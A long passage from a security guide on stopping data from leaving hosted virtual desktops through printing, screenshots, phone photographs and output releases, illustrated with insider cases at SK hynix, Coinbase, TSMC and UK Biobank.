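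Windows doesn't block sound redirection by default, and the 2025 changes didn't affect that default. The ordinary redirection settings don't control multimedia redirection, which sends original video to the device and which Microsoft also offers for calls. An administrator who wants a silent session should test it with a real call and a real video.

### Printing

A document can leave a remote session through a printer in several ways, and turning off printer redirection closes only some of them.

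With printer redirection on, the session host sends the document to the user's device, which passes it to a printer. Administrators can't choose which printers to allow. The session gets every printer on the local device, including network printers, according to Microsoft's *Configure printer redirection over the Remote Desktop Protocol*. On a Windows laptop, these normally include a virtual printer that saves documents as PDF files. Printing to it saves a copy to the laptop's disk, even if drive redirection is off. An older Microsoft web client printed only this way, according to *Compare the clients*.

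A session host can also send documents straight to an office printer over the company's network. The user's device isn't involved, so turning off redirection doesn't prevent this. Administrators have to limit which printers and print servers the host can reach. Microsoft suggests its cloud printing service, Universal Print, as an alternative to redirection. The main security advantage of Universal Print is that the organization chooses the printers. Saving a PDF inside the session is less risky because the file stays on the server, but it needs the same output review as any other file there.

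Turning off printing mostly affects people who handle forms, labels or contracts. If some of them need paper, the organization can let them print and log who printed, when, on which printer and how many pages. Windows can keep such a log, but an administrator has to turn it on, and a separate setting determines whether it includes document names. Some products also keep an image of every page, which makes investigations much easier but creates another archive of sensitive documents to protect.

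The other control is release at the printer, where the document waits on a server until the person who sent it taps a badge or enters a code at the machine. This prevents people from leaving salary lists in the tray, and shows that somebody with the right badge was there to collect the pages. It does very little to stop employees from taking their own printouts home.

### The SK hynix case

In 2022, shortly before moving to Huawei for a higher salary, an employee of the South Korean memory chip maker SK hynix printed about 4,000 pages on chip manufacturing and took them. SK hynix had already banned storage devices and kept thorough records of printing, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to 1.5 years in prison* (2024).

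The trial court described the Shanghai office as poorly secured. It thought it reasonable to suspect that the SK Hynix employee had carried about 300 pages a day out of the office in a backpack and a shopping bag, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Employee at SK Hynix Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*. The same article says the printing took four days. Removing the pages at that rate would have taken about two weeks, so either she printed them faster than she carried them out or one of the figures is wrong. The court found no clear evidence that she had used the technology afterwards.

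She received 18 months in prison in November 2024. An appeals court raised the sentence to five years in May 2025 and fined her 30 million won, about $21,500, according to IANS's *Chinese ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to 5 years in prison*. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in August 2025, according to Bizhankook's *Lured by a Sweet Job Offer…*.

SK hynix checks print records for unusual activity by employees who are about to leave, and its internal audits brought the case to light, Bizhankook reports. But she had already printed the pages, and nobody stopped her from taking them out of the building. A daily print limit would have taken effect sooner. At 50 pages a day, 4,000 pages would have taken 80 working days, so she would have had to start months earlier or ask for a higher limit. The ban on storage devices did not stop her because she could still print. A company that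 turns off drives and USB in its virtual desktops but leaves an unlimited office printer connected would have the same weakness.

Print controls have limits too, because they don't stop people from photographing documents. Another SK hynix employee in China printed and photographed documents about image sensors in 2022, and an appeals court upheld his 18-month sentence in August 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*. Bizhankook reported that he photographed about 5,900 pages.

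### How closed paths reopen

An administrator may close every path in the main client program and forget that people can connect in other ways. According to Microsoft, its web client can upload and download files and use printers if the session allows it. Rules that apply only to the phone app don't cover a browser on the same phone. Microsoft describes a second access policy that blocks browsers, but the company's example covers only Apple and Android mobile devices, so a browser on a home PC would need its own rule.

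Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which clients support the one-way clipboard. Its comparison table lists the feature as unsupported on Android, ChromeOS and Meta Quest headsets, but its setup instructions state that the setting doesn't depend on the client. It is safer to block those clients until an administrator has tested them.

Exceptions are the other common cause. Someone needs to print for one afternoon, an administrator adds her to a group that allows it, and two years later she is still in the group. Every exception should have a named owner and an end date, and should allow only one type of redirection for a few people, since a host pool's settings apply to everyone who uses it.

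Microsoft began previewing more flexible, server-enforced exceptions in June 2026. They can allow the clipboard, drives, printers or USB on a company laptop that meets security requirements, and block them when the same person connects from a personal laptop.

Context-based redirection needs careful testing. Administrators first have to remove the ordinary block on the redirection because the most restrictive setting applies, according to Microsoft's *Context-based Redirections (Preview)*. They must also assign the new policy to a group of desktops, because it won't work as intended if assigned to a group of users. A mistake in the assignment could leave the redirection open to everyone, so a permanent block is probably better for the most sensitive desktops.

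### Settings for two groups

A company might have call-center staff who look up customer records on thin clients, and software engineers who edit valuable source code in hosted desktops from company laptops. The session host should enforce all of these settings except the block on web clients, which belongs in the sign-in rules.

| Path | Call-center staff | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | Off. A thin client has no local programs to paste from. | Plain text in, nothing out. They need to paste commands and web addresses, but code should stay inside. |
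| Local drives, phones and cameras | Off. Their work involves records, not files. | Off. Files leave only through an output review. |
| Low-level USB | Off. Ordinary headsets work without it. | Off, except for a single approved device if someone tests hardware. |
| Redirected printers | Off. A home printer would put customer records on paper outside the office. | Off. Printing to PDF would save code on the laptop. |
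| Office printers | None. A central mailing system can send letters. | One, with badge release, a log and a limit of about 50 pages a day. Diagrams sometimes need paper, but whole programs don't. |
| Speakers and microphone | On. They can't take calls otherwise. | On, for meetings. |
| Webcam | Off. Telephone work doesn't need it. | On, for meetings. It only sends video in. |
| Web client | Blocked. The thin client has its own program. | Blocked. Company laptops have the full client, so a browser adds a path without adding much convenience. |

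## Limiting what screenshots and phone cameras can take

Even with every redirection off, the user's device still shows a picture of the session. Someone can copy that picture with a screenshot tool or other software on the device, or photograph the monitor with a phone. Settings in the remote desktop can block most screenshots but have no effect on a phone. Organizations can only address phone cameras by limiting what appears on the screen, tracing photographs after a leak, or controlling the room.

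### Blocking screenshots

Operating systems let a program mark its window as private. The user sees the window normally, but it appears black or blank in screenshots and shared screens. Remote desktop clients use this feature to protect the window that shows the session.

Microsoft's *Enable screen capture protection in Azure Virtual Desktop and Windows 365* describes a setting that blocks screen capture on the user's device. A stricter setting also stops programs on the session host from capturing the hosted screen.

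The client program has to do the blocking, so protection depends on which client people use.

| Client | Microsoft | Citrix |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Yes | Yes |
| Mac | Yes, but some programs may still capture the screen | Yes |
| Linux | Not listed as supported | Yes |
| iPhone and iPad | Only with a separate app policy | Yes, in recent versions |
| Android | Only with a separate app policy | Yes, in recent versions |

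If the session host requires screen capture protection, Microsoft refuses connections from clients that can't provide it, including ChromeOS devices and Meta Quest headsets. Browser users need Edge for Business on Windows and must sign in to a work profile that the organization's policy covers. This works on a personal laptop or one that a contractor's employer manages, but staff using a laptop that the organization itself manages have to use the full client.

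The app policy for phones and browsers doesn't cover the Windows and Mac clients, so people using those clients can still take screenshots if an organization sets only that policy.

Citrix's version can also log attempts to capture the screen. According to Citrix's *App Protection features*, the log includes the device, the title of the protected window, and the name and location of the capture tool. Most entries will probably come from people who pressed Print Screen out of habit, but an unapproved recording program is worth following up.

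Some captures happen without anyone trying to steal data. Recall, a feature of some newer Windows laptops, regularly saves images of the screen so the user can search them later. Citrix describes using its protection to block Recall on laptops with Arm chips. The protection also shows a blank screen to others in a Zoom or Teams meeting, which helps when an employee shares the wrong window.

### Where capture blocking fails

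Microsoft warns that its screen capture protection is weaker than digital rights management, which film studios use against copying. It works only against programs that capture the screen through the operating system's standard features. On Macs, some programs may capture the screen anyway, so Microsoft recommends Windows devices for highly sensitive content.

Citrix also tries to stop untrusted code from loading into its client, where it could interfere with the protection. Citrix says of this feature that "we cannot guarantee full protection in specific configurations and deployments."

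SentryBay's *Zero-Trust protection for Microsoft Azure Virtual Desktop and Windows 365* goes further and argues that people who control their own devices can defeat the blocking built into Microsoft's and VMware's products. SentryBay sells an add-on to fix this, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but its argument is consistent with Microsoft's warning. Capture blocking is much more reliable on a company laptop where the user isn't an administrator and can't install programs.

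When someone opens one remote desktop from inside another, both need screen-capture protection. Citrix warns that if only the inner one has it, a capture tool on the user's device may still work.

Capture blocking also interferes with ordinary work. On Macs, it can blank the windows that people share in Teams. With Citrix, someone who has a protected desktop and an unprotected one open can't take a screenshot of either, even with the protected one minimized. Administrators can exempt a particular program for troubleshooting, but Citrix advises running that program only briefly.

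An employee who can't send the helpdesk a screenshot of an error message may photograph it instead, and the phone may then upload the photograph to a personal cloud account. Blocking capture only on the user's device is therefore better for most staff. They can still take a screenshot inside the session, where the file stays on the server, and attach it to a support ticket there. Blocking capture inside the session too suits the few people who read documents that nobody should copy.

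After turning protection on, an administrator should sign out completely before testing it, because reconnecting to an existing session doesn't apply the change.

### The Coinbase photographs

Customer support staff need to see customers' records to do their jobs, so a criminal who wants the records can pay them to take photographs. In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers outside the US and demanded a $20 million ransom. Some of the workers were employees of TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company, at its center in Indore, India.

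Weiss's *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (2025) describes the most detailed account, an amended class-action complaint against TaskUs. It alleges that one employee began stealing records in September 2024 and sometimes took up to 200 photographs a day. She and others allegedly received $200 a photograph, and her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. At that rate, 200 photographs would have earned $40,000 in a day, so perhaps the buyers didn't pay for every one.

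The records included Social Security numbers and bank details. Criminals used them to pose as Coinbase employees and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. Coinbase said the breach affected more than 69,000 customers.

The size of the conspiracy is in dispute. TaskUs fired 226 people in Indore in January 2025, and the complaint alleges that it did so because it couldn't identify everyone involved. TaskUs calls the allegations meritless and says it found only two employees who stole data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*, TaskUs also said the two were recruited as part of a broader criminal campaign that affected other companies serving the same client.

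Coinbase refused to pay the ransom and offered $20 million for information leading to arrests and convictions. It paid $311.2 million in 2025 to reimburse customers and cover direct legal costs, according to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). In December 2025 its chief executive said that a former customer service agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation has combined customers' lawsuits over the breach in a federal court in New York, and the litigation was ongoing as of Coinbase's annual report.

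A virtual desktop would have made no difference to the phone camera, but the application behind it could have limited what the camera captured. At 200 photographs a day with one customer in each, someone needs 50 working days to photograph 10,000 customers. A cap of 60 lookups a day would stretch that to about 167 days. Opening a record only when that customer has called or written in would work better still, because staff couldn't browse for wealthy targets. The application could also hide most of each Social Security number, since an agent usually needs only the last few digits to check a caller's identity.

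### The TSMC photographs

A limit on lookups protects engineering secrets much less well, as a case at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC shows. A former TSMC engineer had moved to a marketing job at the Taiwan unit of Tokyo Electron, which sells equipment to TSMC. From mid-2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for trade secrets, according to an indictment reported by the Taipei Times (2026). Tokyo Electron allegedly used the material to improve its etching machines and win orders for TSMC's 2-nanometer process, then its newest.

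TechNode (2025) reports that employees took advantage of remote work to photograph confidential documents with their phones, and that a former engineer took over 700 photographs. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Liberty Times, reports that one of the people involved took nearly a thousand. Newsday reports that the court found the former engineer had photographed, copied and passed on the material.

In April 2026 the court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Two TSMC engineers who had helped him received sentences of three and two years. Another TSMC employee, charged over older 14-nanometer technology, received six years. The court gave a Tokyo Electron employee a suspended sentence of ten months and the company a suspended penalty of NT$150 million, about $4.8 million. All the rulings were open to appeal.

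In the TSMC 2nm leak, only twelve pages contained what Taiwanese law treats as national core technology, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Leak Update* (2025). Someone can photograph twelve pages in about a minute, so no reasonable daily limit would have protected them.

TSMC's monitoring eventually detected irregularities, and the company investigated and filed a complaint on July 8, 2025. Records from its employee monitoring system were also part of the evidence in the 14-nanometer case, according to an earlier report in the Taipei Times (2026). But if the indictment is right about when the requests began, the leak may have lasted up to two years before the complaint. It would have been safer to let engineers open most documents at home but the most valuable pages only in a supervised room.

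### Visible watermarks

A visible watermark puts identifying information over the whole session, so that it appears in any photograph of the screen. Microsoft's *Watermarking in Azure Virtual Desktop* describes a pattern of faint QR codes, each containing an identification number for the connection or the device. If a photograph turns up on a website or a suspect's phone, an administrator can trace it in three steps:

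1. Scan one of the QR codes to get the connection number. Part of the number may be enough.
2. Search for it in the connection logs.
3. Read off which user was connected, and when.

This works only if the organization keeps its logs. One that deletes them after 90 days couldn't trace a photograph from a leak that lasted two years.

Citrix's text watermark shows the user's name and the session host's name by default, in the center and four corners of the screen. Administrators can add network addresses and the time of connection. A name is probably a better deterrent than a QR code containing a connection number, because users see their own name all day. But a name also identifies the employee to everyone who sees a leaked photograph, while the QR code means nothing to outsiders.

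Citrix's *Session watermark* states plainly that the watermark "is not a security feature" and doesn't guarantee that a leak can be traced. There are several gaps to check before relying on one:

- Microsoft's watermark covers full desktops but not published applications. The single-program session that suits a call center therefore has none. VMware lists published applications among the sessions that Horizon's watermark covers.
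- A direct connection with Microsoft's older client, bypassing Azure Virtual Desktop, has no watermark. Administrators should block such connections.
- With Citrix, a screenshot taken on the session host lacks the watermark. With Horizon, so does a session recorded in Zoom or Webex.
- Citrix's watermark causes a significant rise in network traffic and processor use, according to Citrix's *Session watermark policy settings*, so a company may want it only on its more sensitive desktops.

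At Microsoft's default spacing, the QR codes cover only about a sixth of the screen, so a close-up photo of one table might not include a whole code. Packing the codes closer together or making them darker makes it more likely that a photo will capture a readable one, but it also makes spreadsheets tiring to read. Microsoft recommends experimenting with the opacity and leaving the other settings alone.

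A watermark identifies the session, not the person holding the phone. If a relative photographs an unlocked screen, or an intruder takes over the session, the watermark still points to the employee. Investigators should check door records, login times and the files opened before accusing anyone.

Watermarks also help identify a leaker only if somebody finds the photograph. In the Coinbase case, the criminals wanted the names and account details and had no reason to publish the pictures. A thief who retypes a page leaves no watermark in the copy. Watermarking every customer record with the user's name might still have discouraged some of the staff, because any picture they sold would have given the buyer evidence against them.

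### Hidden watermarks

A hidden watermark changes the brightness or color of small areas of the screen too slightly for people to notice. Some systems designed for documents shift the spacing between letters or words instead. Software designed to detect the pattern can recover a number from a photograph and match it to a session, as with a QR code. Users can't easily crop out or cover a mark they can't see, and it doesn't obscure what they're reading. But it deters people only if they know about it, so organizations should tell staff that it exists.

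Recovering the number from a photograph is difficult. The phone is usually at an angle, the picture may be blurred, and the screen's pixels can interfere with the camera's to produce wavy stripes. Messaging apps then compress the image, which removes the fine detail that holds the mark. Black text on a white page is especially difficult because it has little texture in which to hide the mark.

Developers of these systems often report bit accuracy, the share of individual ones and zeros that the software recovers correctly. This figure is easy to misread because tracing a leak requires the whole number. Suppose a system hides a 32-bit session number and recovers each bit correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 32 right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 32 times, or about 19%. At 99% bit accuracy, it is about 72%.

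Repeating the mark makes the number much easier to recover. If the screen contains five copies, each read with 95% bit accuracy, and the software takes a majority vote on each bit, it recovers the complete number about 96% of the time. That figure assumes independent errors and five visible copies, but one blurred photograph damages every copy, and a close-up may contain only one or two. Most systems also add error-correcting bits, which let the software repair a limited number of mistakes.

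A buyer should therefore ask how often the system recovers the complete session number from phone photographs of ordinary documents, including cropped ones that have passed through a messaging app. How often it returns the wrong number is just as important, because a mistake could get an innocent employee fired. The most convincing evidence would be a trial on the organization's own screens, with a few staff photographing test documents on their own phones.

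### How fast a screen can leak a file

Photographing readable text from a screen is fairly slow. Someone who took 200 photographs a day, as alleged in the Coinbase case, would collect roughly a megabyte of text a day if each screen held about 5,000 characters. At that rate, the ten million characters of source code in the earlier example would take ten days.

Machine-readable data can leave through the display much faster. *CyberEye* (Wei, 2022) transferred a 5,128-kilobyte file in 1,797 seconds in a test on a Citrix desktop and recovered it exactly. That is about 2.9 kilobytes a second, or 10 megabytes an hour. The transfer didn't depend on permission to copy files out of the session.

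| What leaves | Size | Time at Wei's rate |
|---|---|---|
| One source file | 200 kilobytes | About 70 seconds |
| All the source code in the example | 10 megabytes | Just under an hour |
| Customer database | 2 gigabytes | About 8 days |
| The largest single transfer described in the UNC3753 campaign | 14.4 gigabytes | About 58 days |
| Very large binary file, such as a set of model weights | 2 terabytes | About 22 years |

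These times assume the transfer never stops. Someone who could transfer data for only an hour a day would need almost four years to copy the 14.4 gigabytes.

The rate comes from one researcher's test on a 2015 laptop, and Wei chose reliability over speed, so a newer setup could well be faster. At ten times the rate, the 14.4 gigabytes would take about six days and the two-terabyte file a little over two years. The source file would take seven seconds instead of seventy, but it was already unsafe at the slower rate.

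For small files, a display-only session gives almost no protection against a determined insider with some technical skill. The largest files would take so long to transfer through the display that a thief would look for another route. Defenders can do the most to protect files between these sizes. Capture blocking should stop the route that Wei tested, as long as it works on the user's device. Blocking incoming files from the user's drives and allowing only approved programs on the session host also make such a transfer much harder. Bandwidth logs can help too. Editing text normally uses very little bandwidth, so hours of heavy screen traffic from someone who does that work would be worth investigating.

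### Phone bans, lockers and privacy screens

The surest way to stop photographs is to keep cameras away from the screen. The usual measures differ mainly in whom they stop.

| Measure | What it does well | What it misses | Works at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule against phones | Makes clear what is forbidden and supports dismissal | Anyone willing to break it | Only on trust |
| Phone lockers at the door | Remove most cameras from the room | A second phone, a watch or glasses with a camera | No |
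| Supervisor or open seating | Makes photographing a screen risky | Supervisors who take part | No |
| Privacy screen | Blocks the view from the side, on a train or in a café | The user, and anyone directly behind | Yes |
| Webcam monitoring | May detect a raised phone or a second person | A phone outside the camera's view | Yes, but intrusively |

Lockers work best in a room with one entrance and a guard or supervisor who enforces the rule for everybody, including managers. The complaint against TaskUs alleges that team leaders and operations managers joined the scheme. If so, a rule that relied on them to enforce it would have failed. A guard from another department, or occasional searches, would be harder to corrupt.

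Phone bans also cause practical problems. Parents want their children's school to be able to reach them, and some people use a phone to manage diabetes or a hearing aid. The employer needs a desk number that schools and families can call, and a procedure for medical exceptions. Anyone who approves logins on a phone needs a hardware token instead. Employers tend to abandon phone lockers that cause long queues at the start of a shift.

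A privacy screen is a plastic filter that makes the monitor look dark from the side. It is cheap and useful for people who travel, but it doesn't stop the user from taking screenshots or photographing the monitor.

### Watching people at home

Employers can't control who or what enters the room when staff work from home. Some monitoring products use the laptop's camera to check for a phone pointed at the screen, an unfamiliar face or an empty chair. If they detect one, they blank the session or alert a supervisor.

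The most obvious objection is that the camera films the employee's home. It may pick up children, visitors, medicines or religious objects, none of which is the employer's business, and housemates have not agreed to be filmed. Being watched all day is also stressful, and employees may suspect that a tool bought to prevent data theft will end up being used to time their bathroom breaks. In 2022 a Dutch court ruled against Chetu, a Florida software company that had dismissed a remote worker in the Netherlands for refusing to keep his webcam on during the whole workday.

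Another objection to monitoring software on personal computers is that it may reveal what the owner does outside work. SentryBay points out that security software on a home device can report every website and program the owner opens, and that enrolling the device gives the employer some control over it. A contractor with several clients may have good reason to refuse monitoring and enrollment by any of them. SentryBay sells an alternative, but it is right that people will avoid a system they believe is used to spy on them, even if it isn't.

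Employers can reply that customers' privacy matters too. The Coinbase breach exposed tens of thousands of people to fraud, and none of them had any say in where the support staff worked. An employer can also make monitoring less intrusive by using software that analyzes the camera image on the laptop itself and sends only alerts, blurs the background, and runs only while a sensitive program is open. It can offer a desk in the office to staff who dislike being monitored, but that isn't a realistic option for someone hired to work from another city.

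Some protection needs very little access to the device. Microsoft's capture blocking for browsers applies to the work profile in Edge and doesn't require people to enroll their personal computers. It works without filming anyone, though it can't detect a phone pointed at the screen.

False alarms further weaken the case for webcams. If a company monitors 500 people and the software wrongly flags each of them once a week, perhaps for answering a call or holding up a coffee cup, reviewers would have 500 clips to watch. At three minutes each, that is 25 hours of work a week, and after a month of false alarms the reviewers may well miss someone photographing the screen. A thief who knows where the camera points can also keep a phone out of its view.

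Continuous webcam monitoring is therefore hard to justify for most home workers, because it intrudes on everyone and is likely to catch mainly careless thieves. Limiting what people can open at home, as in the Coinbase and TSMC examples, would give more protection without filming anyone.

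## Letting approved results out of the hosted environment

Even when every path through the user's device is closed, the session host still has its own network connection, which is usually much faster than a home laptop's. If the host can reach the internet, the user (or whoever has taken over the session) can upload files directly from the server, as the UNC3753 attackers almost certainly did with 14.4 gigabytes.

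### Minimum rules for the servers

Three rules close most of this gap.

1. **No general internet access.** A firewall blocks every outgoing connection that an administrator hasn't specifically allowed. It should sit on the network, because someone who gains control of the session host can change the host's own settings. People who need to look things up can use a browser on their own device.
2. **Few destinations.** The list should name particular servers, such as the team's file store. A large public storage or code-hosting service is a poor choice because it holds strangers' accounts as well as the company's, so a user could upload files to a personal account there. The company's own email server is also a way out if it forwards attachments to outside addresses.
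3. **Volume alerts.** The network counts how much each host sends, apart from screen images, and warns someone when the total is unusual.

An alert alone may come too late to stop data theft. Suppose a desktop normally sends 50 megabytes a day and the alert goes off at 500. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, an intruder would reach that threshold in 40 seconds and finish copying 14.4 gigabytes in about 19 minutes. Few security teams respond that fast at night, so sensitive hosts also need an outbound data limit that cuts the connection automatically.

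These rules also block software updates, code libraries and finished work. If people have no approved way to get a chart into a presentation, they will photograph it or press for a firewall exception.

### Secure research environments

Health services and statistical agencies have a lot of experience with releasing results from hosted environments. Their researchers may not download the records they analyze, but they have to take out results to publish them. They work in a trusted research environment, also called a secure data environment, which keeps the data and analysis software on controlled servers. The UK has about 100 such environments for health data, according to *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026). Most have an "airlock", where files wait for an output review before they leave.

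Many of these environments follow the Five Safes, a framework from Britain's Office for National Statistics that covers people, projects, data, settings and outputs. A remote desktop mainly provides the safe setting, while the airlock provides safe outputs. A company that treats the desktop as the whole security system can easily overlook outputs.

Reviewing everything equally strictly would waste a lot of time. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019), a design from the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, sorts projects into five tiers of sensitivity and recommends rules for each. The rules cover bringing in data and software, taking data out, user access and users' devices. Each project gets a separate environment with the rules for its tier. A team studying traffic counts doesn't have to work under rules meant for patient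 records, and a mistake in one project's settings is less likely to expose another project's data.

A company might need only three tiers of review: automatic checks for routine material, one reviewer for customer data and source code, and two reviewers for its most valuable designs.

### Releasing a file

Suppose a researcher has used hospital records to make a table and a chart for a journal article.

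1. **Request.** She puts both files in a release folder and states what they contain, which data they came from and who will receive them. The system locks the files so that nobody can swap in different ones after approval.
2. **Automatic checks.** Software rejects files it can't inspect, such as encrypted archives. It flags unusually large files, columns that look like patient numbers, hidden spreadsheet sheets and very small counts.
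3. **Human review.** Someone outside her project opens the files and approves them, rejects them or asks for changes. The reviewer checks only whether they reveal protected data, and leaves the quality of the statistics to the journal.
4. **Release.** The system copies the approved files to one agreed place. The download link expires after a week.
5. **Log.** The system keeps a copy of what left, with the names of the requester and reviewer, the time and the reason.

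The reviewer needs a time limit too, perhaps two working days. If the deadline passes, the request should go to another reviewer. Releasing the file automatically would let someone get it out by flooding the queue with requests.

Audit logs do little unless someone reviews them. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that the logs must be linked to institutional accountability for what happens to data after access is granted. For example, a named person could review a sample of releases each month and have the authority to suspend an account.

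### What a reviewer looks for

A file with one row per patient is easy to reject, but small counts are harder to spot. UK Biobank (2026), a large health study, advises its researchers to suppress very small numbers or round them to a base of at least five. The totals have to change as well. If a table hides one group but shows 31 and 27 patients in the other two and a total of 60, anyone can work out that the hidden group has two.

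Two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal personal information when compared. If last month's table covered 60 patients and this month's covers all but one of them, the difference between the tables describes the missing patient. Reviewers therefore need to see earlier releases, which is another reason to keep copies in the log.

Charts need careful review because a scatterplot can have one dot per patient, and a chart pasted from a spreadsheet may contain the whole table it was made from. A flat image and a plain table are easier to review than a finished article.

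AI models trained on the data are even harder to check before release. UK Biobank's oversight committee sees a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce participants' records. A reviewer can't detect that risk by opening the file, so it is safer to keep the model inside the hosted environment and release only its performance figures.

Statistical rules don't work well for companies that protect source code or designs. A minimum count can't make a chip layout safe to release, and a reviewer has to understand a secret to recognize it in a diagram. An engineer from a neighboring team will probably do this better than a security officer, but the company has to pay for the engineer's time.

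### Bringing code and data in

Files coming in can carry malware or tools that make it easier to get data out. Outside data is a risk too, because someone could match a list of names and birth dates against medical records that have no names.

1. **Request.** The user names the file, its source and its purpose.
2. **Automatic checks.** Software scans it for malware in a separate area that has no access to the sensitive data.
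3. **Human review.** For data, someone considers what it could reveal in combination with what is already inside. For code, the reviewer checks that it comes from a known source and that the project needs it.
4. **Transfer.** The system copies the file in through a route that can't carry anything back.
5. **Log and time limit.** The system records the transfer, and the permission ends with the project.

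Nobody can review every software library by hand, because one data-analysis program may depend on hundreds. The usual solution is a mirror, an internal copy of a public software collection that session hosts can read but not change. An organization can limit the mirror to approved libraries and hold back new versions, except urgent security fixes, for a week or two so that others have time to discover malicious ones. If a malicious library still gets in, the outbound rules make it much harder for it to send data out.

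### What left UK Biobank before and after its move

UK Biobank holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. When it opened in 2012, researchers could download data without names or other direct identifiers, under a contract that required them to keep the data secure and delete it when their project ended. In 2021 UK Biobank launched a hosted analysis platform for all researchers, partly because whole genomes were too large to download. Most other data remained downloadable until mid-2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default and allowed only limited exceptions.

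Most of the data that left UK Biobank before mid-2024 did so with permission. Researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received downloads. Some later published participants' data by accident when they shared their analysis code on public sites such as GitHub. UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022, according to a message to participants from its chief executive, Rory Collins. Rocher and Morley write in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that UK Biobank has since issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. Citing a March 2026 *Guardian* investigation, they describe one file with millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for over 400,000 participants.

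Moving to a hosted platform couldn't recover those copies. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects still held downloaded data, and about 700 institutions had failed to confirm deleting theirs after their contracts ended. A file that appears online today may therefore have been downloaded years ago.

The known leaks from the platform itself came to light in April 2026, when an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings, one of which offered data on all 500,000 participants. Alibaba removed them, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

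UK Biobank had marked its own files on the platform as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed their results. Nothing checked whether those files contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people behind all three listings modified the data and then exported it. In two cases, the project's lead researcher said someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account.

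Some of this is uncertain. The committee relied heavily on accounts from the institutions involved, which UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify. The project behind the first listing also held older downloads. For the second listing, a screenshot matched one project but the dataset investigators later obtained matched another, and nobody has explained why. UK Biobank is reviewing platform logs going back to mid-2024, but they may be incomplete.

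### Why the output check came too late

The gap was already known. *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), published in March by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, noted that the platform seemed to have no output checking. In 2025, UK Biobank had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had such a check. UK Biobank was already buying an automated one.

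UK Biobank therefore accepted that new medical records needed an output review while hospital diagnoses stayed on a platform without one. This is hard to defend, but UK Biobank had a serious reason. It estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Holding only large files for review would have been a cheaper stopgap. A table with 60 bytes on each of 500,000 people is 30 megabytes, much larger than an ordinary chart. Some legitimate genetic results are even larger, so they would have been held too.

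The company that runs the platform watched for unusual downloads, but its alerts came after the downloads had happened. UK Biobank's separate searches for exposed data missed the listings, and it might never have known about them without the tip-off.

The committee is too optimistic in saying that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once an output check is in place. A competent reviewer would stop a table of 500,000 patients, but someone with a borrowed account could still photograph the screen or hide a few records in a genuine result. UK Biobank also needs to make accounts harder to share.

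Researchers also disagree about how much harm these leaks can do. Collins points out that UK Biobank has no evidence of anyone being identified against their will, and that the participant whom the *Guardian* identified had volunteered her details. Rocher and Morley note that individual records are often unique, and that two easily known facts were enough to find hers. Their argument is stronger, because a relative or colleague might know the same two facts. Reviewers shouldn't release individual records just because the names are missing.

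UK Biobank closed the platform on April 23, which stopped analyses in progress, and told 28,582 researchers to expect it back in early May. Some said they would miss thesis deadlines and conference submissions. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would be unable to download any results. Manual checks with limited capacity would follow, then an automated system by early 2027. According to the committee's detailed timetable, that work will end between April and June 2027. UK Biobank also plans to block uploads from untrusted sources, according to *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*.

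In mid-September, researchers were still asking when they could regain access. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, a notice for a December 16 event, describes a "staged reopening". Adding an output review to a busy system has taken many months, so it is much better to build the review before admitting users.

Jefferson and Smith blame part of the problem on the lack of mandatory standards, which leaves each institution to choose its own protections, and they call for independent accreditation. The government has since set expectations for genomic data. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published in July, covers how government-funded holders should decide who gets access and how.

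### How many reviewers the queue needs

Suppose 200 researchers each make two release requests a week, and each review takes 15 minutes. That is 400 requests and 100 hours of review a week. If a full-time reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on reviews, the organization needs at least four reviewers.

Four reviewers have 120 hours a week, which leaves little slack. If requests double for one week before a conference, 80 hours of work will remain when the week ends. A request made then will wait more than three working days, and the backlog will take four weeks to clear. If one reviewer goes on vacation in an ordinary week, the queue will grow by 40 requests.

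| Change to the example | Reviewer hours a week |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Two reviewers check every request | 200 |
| Each researcher makes one larger request a week, taking 25 minutes | 83 |
| Software clears half the requests, and the rest take 20 minutes each | 67 |

The last row assumes longer reviews because software will clear the easy files and leave the difficult ones to people.

UK Biobank's estimate of 80 staff looks reasonable by this measure. At 30 hours each, they could do 9,600 fifteen-minute reviews a week, enough for one request from each of its 28,582 researchers about every three weeks. If those researchers made two requests a week, as in the example, UK Biobank would need more than 470 reviewers.

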